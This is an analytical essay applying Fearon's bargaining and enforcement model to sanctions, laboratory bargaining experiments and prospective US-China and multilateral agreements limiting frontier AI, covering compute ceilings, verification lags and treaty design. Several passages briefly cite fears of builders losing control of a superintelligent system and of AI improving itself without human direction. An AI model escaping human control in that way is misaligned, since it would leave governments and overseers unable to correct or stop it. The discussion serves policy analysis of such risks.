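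Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009), in *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, tried to measure the shadow of the future across many pairs of states. They studied when bargaining occurs, using a framework that divides cooperation into three phases. They assumed that the shadow is longer when the two states belong to more of the same international organisations, when their economies grow faster, and when their governments do not face an election soon. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, welcomed the attempt but doubted that these indicators measure only the shadow of the future. The doubt is reasonable because shared membership of an organisation, for instance, may also make it easier to meet and to monitor a deal.

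### Why joint sanctions fail

Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, used Fearon's two phases to explain a puzzle about economic sanctions. Earlier statistical studies had found either no relation or a negative one between the number of countries joining sanctions and their success, although sanctions should work better when more countries join, since the target has fewer places to trade. Drezner studied sanctions episodes from 1914 to 1990, about 110 in most of his regressions, and asked whether joint sanctions fail because of hard bargaining or because the coalitions fall apart.

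He reasoned that if bargaining were to blame, wide coalitions should form mainly in disputes where both sides expect lasting consequences and refuse to give way. He took territorial quarrels and hostile relations as signs of such disputes, and neither was significantly linked to wider cooperation. Bargaining inside the coalition might also do harm if countries can unite only around a principle, such as sovereignty, and then cannot compromise on it. But disputes over sovereignty did not lead to significantly longer sanctions.

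The enforcement explanation did better. Drezner scored cooperation on a four-step scale. Without the backing of an international organisation, each step up was associated with significantly smaller concessions from the target (a coefficient of −0.59). With backing, the coefficient rose by 0.92 and became positive. On his other measure of success, the added effect of backing fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065).

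He attributes the failures to governments that join a coalition and later leave it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the other main grain exporters promised not to exploit an American embargo. The Soviet Union then offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina declined to take part. Australia and Canada later increased their own sales, and in 1980 the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain. A target that foresees such defections has good reason to wait. In these cases, weak enforcement among the sanctioning countries prolongs their standoff with the target.

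This seems to contradict Fearon, who expected problems over terms to stand out in the cases scholars observe, but Drezner's sample has its own selection effect. In 61 of 110 episodes the leading country had no cooperation from others, and the data do not separate coalitions that nobody wanted from those that failed because states could not agree on terms. His results are therefore better evidence about what happens to coalitions after they form than about why they fail to form. He also found that sanctions lasted significantly longer between hostile states than between friendly ones. Since he uses hostility as a sign that states expect further conflict, this could mean that they hold out longer when they see more at stake in the future, but it could equally mean that enemies find it harder to settle anything.

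### Conflict in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher can set the chance that a relationship will continue instead of guessing how leaders see the future. Tingley had pairs of people divide a prize worth 1 in each round. One player proposed a split. If the responder refused, both lost 0.2, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in every later round. The responder had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30 percent from the second round on. The probability of another round was either 0.3 or 0.7, and 36 people took part at each setting.

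When the chance of another round is 0.7, a rational responder should fight immediately, because fighting in the first round is worth about 2.13 on average. Even if the proposer gave up the entire first prize, peace would be worth only about 1.56, because the responder would have to accept poor offers from then on. When the chance of another round is 0.3, fighting is worth 0.8, and a first offer of 0.73 is enough to prevent it.

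The subjects' refusals moved in the predicted direction but stayed far from the predicted levels. In theory, responders should refuse every first offer at the high setting and none at the low one. Once they had some experience of the game, they refused 63 percent at the high setting and 51 percent at the low one, a difference that was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). The gap was much larger among offers of at least 0.7, where they refused 61 percent at the high setting and 35 percent at the low one. Before they had that experience, their overall refusal rates were almost identical at the two settings.

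McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in the working paper *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (journal version 2014), gave 72 people a simpler choice. In each match, two players could split 100 points every round, and each gave up 30 to maintain their position, leaving 20 apiece. If either player chose a coin toss instead, the winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 in the first round and got nothing after that. With no chance of a second round, splitting was worth 20 points to each player and the coin toss 5 on average. With a 75 percent chance of each further round, splitting was worth an average of 80 points and the toss 155.

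| Chance of another round | Players choosing the coin toss | Matches in which both chose to split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 8% |

McBride and Skaperdas took these three probabilities from Pedro Dal Bó, whose 2005 experiment on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is part of the evidence that a longer future encourages cooperation. The effect of a longer future appears to depend on the game people are playing.

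Neither experiment tests Fearon's argument about holding out for better terms. Tingley based his game on Fearon's 1995 model of preventive war. The responder fights because the proposer will soon be stronger and cannot commit to being generous later, which is a commitment problem like the one behind relative-gains fears. McBride and Skaperdas's players gamble on a fight because the winner removes a rival for good and no longer has to pay for defence. In both games the fight settles who controls the prize from then on, and nobody waits for the other side to concede. A closer test would keep the players' strength fixed, offer them two possible splits, and charge them for each round without agreement. The experimenter would then vary only how long the chosen split was likely to last, and record how long one player took to give in.

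## What the model implies for agreements on AI

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had held a first session by late September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) then announced a second round for November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. In his remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he mentioned unspecified safeguards but no inspections.

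None of these steps limits what either country may build. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global rules while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Fearon expects governments that doubt they could enforce a deal to talk about monitoring or sign something vague. The record so far looks like that, but it also looks like Deadlock, in which Washington prefers an unlimited race to any limit Beijing would accept. If the situation is Deadlock, Fearon's model would not apply.

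Britain is trying to bring in more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out its four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The guardrails include no limits on development and no penalties, so governments could sign the compact without settling who gives up what. Harder bargaining may begin over the technical standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, names American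 reservations and Chinese ambitions among the obstacles.

Fearon wrote in 1998 about trade, arms and money, so applying his model to AI is an inference. The figures below come from the earlier illustrative example.

### Catching a violation in time

How long a violation goes unanswered depends partly on what the agreement restricts. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, with NATO's members and China as signatories. Finke credits Aarne and Petrie (2025) and Scher and Thiergart (2025) with the proposal that signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt the others' development by withholding a key. This would cut the response time to almost nothing, but Finke plans for the case where nobody has built such a system and a cheater mainly risks its reputation.

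In that case, a state that caught a cheater might need to build more computing capacity before it could respond. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. In the running example at r = 0.10, the state with the smaller share tolerates a detection lag of about fifteen months. Construction would take four to twelve of those months, leaving three to eleven to discover the violation. If cheating yielded 50 a year instead of 10, the state would tolerate a lag of only about three months.

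Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that governments would accept the monitoring this requires. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, but civilian and military AI are closely entwined and often work identically. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that governments and companies make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. An "AI cartel" of leading states and firms would set the standards, and companies would join to win government business and avoid losing access to markets.

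In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about monitoring. They expect a state project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) to be separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Recent events fit Vaynman and Volpe's account better. Burnham warned of AI that could improve itself without human direction just after questioning the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both commercial developers.

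Fearon's formula treats the detection lag as fixed. If governments have to reveal secrets to shorten it, they will also bargain over inspection rights, much as they did in the test-ban talks. The country with more valuable secrets would risk more by accepting the same monitoring.

### What the two sides would contest

A ceiling on computing power could create a distribution problem. Equal ceilings could let a country that is behind catch up, while ceilings proportional to what each country has now would preserve the leader's advantage. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so Washington and Beijing would probably rank the two versions differently, even if both preferred either one to an open race. Agreeing on a ceiling would also settle only part of how the benefits are divided. Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under it, which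 would favour the country with better researchers.

Export controls on chips would make the terms of an agreement harder to settle. Bessent said that China could buy nothing more advanced than Nvidia's H200 chip, and in November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the strains on the two countries' détente. Beijing could ask Washington to lift the controls in return for accepting limits, while Washington might see them as the way to keep its lead.

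Each side might also expect its bargaining position to improve with time. Bessent noted that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A Chinese official with more faith in that industry would expect the controls to hurt China less every year. Dulles made a similar judgment about the Soviet economy in 1955.

Governments would also argue over inspectors' access and who shares in benefits such as use of the most capable models. If these disputes pushed the rival deals from 0.7/0.3 splits to 0.9/0.1, the average delay at r = 0.10 would rise from about 1.5 years to 3.6.

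### Whether leaders believe in the danger

Suppose an uncontrolled race is much worse for both states than in the example. Raising each state's cost of noncooperation from 1 to 5 cuts the expected delay at r = 0.10 from about 1.5 years to 0.4. It also makes enforcement easier, since the side with the smaller share would tolerate a detection lag of about 4.4 years, up from 1.26.

The effect depends on what leaders believe. A 5 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe would add the required 4 a year to a state's costs only if its leaders counted the catastrophe as a loss of 80. That loss is eight times the present value of the yearly benefits the two states together would get from the deal.

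Some officials describe the danger in strong terms. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted Burnham on "a dangerous tipping point" and the AI Security Institute on the "significant limitations" of current safety methods. Before the September summit, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the two leaders' agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that expects to win a race counts some of the race's results as gains, so it loses less from noncooperation.

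What leaders say in public is weak evidence of what they believe. In Fearon's model, when each state knows only its own cost of delay, the state with the lower cost wins, so a government gains by appearing unworried. Talking openly about catastrophe suggests that it needs an agreement soon. Roytburg describes American and Chinese officials quietly discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public. A government might behave that way because it is bluffing about its costs or because its officials disagree.

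The US-China dialogue could therefore do more than prevent misunderstandings. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If the tests gave both governments the same alarming evidence at the same time, both would have more reason to settle, and neither would have to reveal its fears first.

### How long the terms would matter

AI could raise or lower the model's discount rate. If a settlement fixed the balance of power permanently, the side with the better terms would keep them indefinitely, so both sides would have good reason to hold out. If new technology were likely to overtake the settlement within a few years, the terms would matter less, but the threat of losing the deal would also do less to deter cheating.

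In Fearon's framework, a yearly chance that events will make the deal worthless adds to the discount rate, r. The table starts from a rate of 0.10 and the original 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7 deals. It shows the average length of the standoff if both deals are enforceable, and the longest detection lag at which both are enforceable.

| Yearly chance that events overtake the deal | Discount rate r | Average delay | Longest tolerable lag |
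|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 18 months | 15 months |
| 10% | 0.20 | 9 months | 8 months |
| 40% | 0.50 | 4 months | 3 months |

If the deal has a 40 percent chance of ending each year, it lasts an average of two and a half years, and the states spend about four months bargaining over it. But they must be able to detect and respond to a violation within three months. Quick verification would therefore help with bargaining too, by letting governments make short-lived agreements that are easier to settle.

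Politics can also shorten a deal's life. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An agreement that depended on their rapport might not survive the end of Trump's term in January 2029.

### Trust, terms and commitment

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could largely prevent a race. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. Rivals might then attack a project to build superintelligence before it was finished. Its builders might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's forces. Even if they kept control, the people in charge could gain enough power at home to end democratic government. Katzke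 and Futerman conclude that these dangers create a trust dilemma, in which states would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if they expected others to.

In Fearon's terms, a state in a trust dilemma gets less from cheating than from complying when its partner complies. This removes the enforcement problem he modelled, so both rival deals hold at any discount rate, but the bargaining problem remains. At r = 0.20, neither deal would last in the running example. In a trust dilemma, the states could spend an average of nine months at that rate fighting over which deal to adopt.

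A trust dilemma, like the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, has only one cooperative outcome, so it leaves out the dispute over which agreement to choose. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from pursuing a general technological lead, and they think the United States could continue to pursue that lead. China might want an agreement to restrict more than the race to superintelligence.

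The split of benefits also affects how much trust each state needs. Suppose a state's payoff is 0 from racing alone, -11 from being left behind, and -1 from a mutual race. In a single round, a state with a 0.7 share of the benefits would hold back only if it were at least 93 percent sure that the other would too. With a 0.3 share, it would need to be 97 percent sure. The side with the worse terms therefore needs better verification.

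If AI shifts power quickly, the main obstacle to agreement may be the commitment problem behind relative-gains fears. Better terms now would not help a state whose partner could later take them back. Bessent argued for keeping the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which suggests that security fears play some part alongside commercial rivalry.

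Fearon's own chapter in Kreps and colleagues suggests that this fear has limits between nuclear powers. According to the editors' summary, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would not end these states' vulnerability to each other's weapons. A state could not test a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence under real conditions, and its opponent could use decoys, disconnect critical systems from networks, or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

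If he is right, Washington or Beijing could accept the worse side of an AI deal without risking conquest, and a dispute over terms becomes the more likely obstacle to agreement. His argument also undermines the assumption of a decisive advantage, which Katzke and Futerman made for the sake of argument. It is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons, and it does not rule out economic pressure. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could still cause a commitment problem.

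Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion. Both governments have reason to fear this, whoever leads the race, so limits aimed at this danger might be easier to agree on than limits on national power. According to the editors, the authors broadly agree that traditional forms of arms control are poorly suited to artificial general intelligence.

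### Designing an agreement

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, proposed that governments design institutions to suit the problems they face. They expected severe distribution problems to lead to more flexible terms and wider membership, and severe enforcement problems to lead to stronger central bodies and narrower membership. An AI agreement could face both problems, in which case these expectations would conflict on whom to include.

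A fixed term makes a bad deal easier to accept, and in the running example a five-year limit cut the average standoff to about half a year. If the parties had a new standoff at every renewal, though, three standoffs over fifteen years would lose about as much time as a single one over a permanent deal. Keeping the old terms in force during renewal talks would avoid that loss, but the side those terms favour would have little reason to hurry. Finke also warns that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand. The agreement would then have to restrict those preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce.

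Governments could instead agree to end the limits once there was evidence that development had become safe. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. The parties could then sign before agreeing on what counts as safe. But they would probably disagree over who ran the organisation, because its rulings would determine when each country could resume development.

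Finke ranks the accuracy of such conditions above the ease of verifying them. This makes sense if the aim is to lift the limits only when the risk has fallen, but it makes the limits harder to enforce. If nobody can be sure whether the conditions are met, a state that resumes development early can claim to be complying.

A right to withdraw would reassure a government that expects its view of AI to change. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period he bases on the fastest data centre construction. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010. Notice gives the remaining parties time to respond before the leaver's limits end, but it does not help against secret cheating. An easy exit also makes all parties less confident that the deal will last.

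Side payments could bring rival proposals closer together. If the state that won the better terms paid the other 0.15 a year, the rival deals would become the 0.55/0.45 and 0.45/0.55 splits considered earlier, with an average standoff of about four months. The payments would also help enforcement by raising the lag that the poorer side tolerates from 1.26 years to 1.41. They should come in instalments, since a state that has already received everything has less reason to comply. Payment in advanced chips could weaken enforcement. If the chips raised the recipient's gain from cheating from 10 to 12, the tolerable lag would fall to 1.18 years, which is shorter than with no payments.

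Deadlines help only if missing them has consequences. The US-China trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, but the two governments have extended it before. Britain's G20 presidency will end whether or not there is a compact, but the main consequence of failure might be embarrassment, mostly for Britain. A firmer deadline would carry an automatic penalty, such as the loss of a trade benefit that both sides value. However, negotiators short of time may leave inspection rules vague, which could make an agreement harder to enforce.

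A small group could deprive a holdout of its veto by going ahead without it. Burnham's coalition and Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would both allow this. The group would have to penalize states that stayed outside, for instance by restricting access to its markets. Otherwise outsiders could ignore the limits while members were held back by them, and members might leave, as members of some coalitions in Drezner's sanctions study did. An agreement on common testing standards could start without China or the United States, but members would find it hard to keep to strict limits while either country kept advancing rapidly without them.
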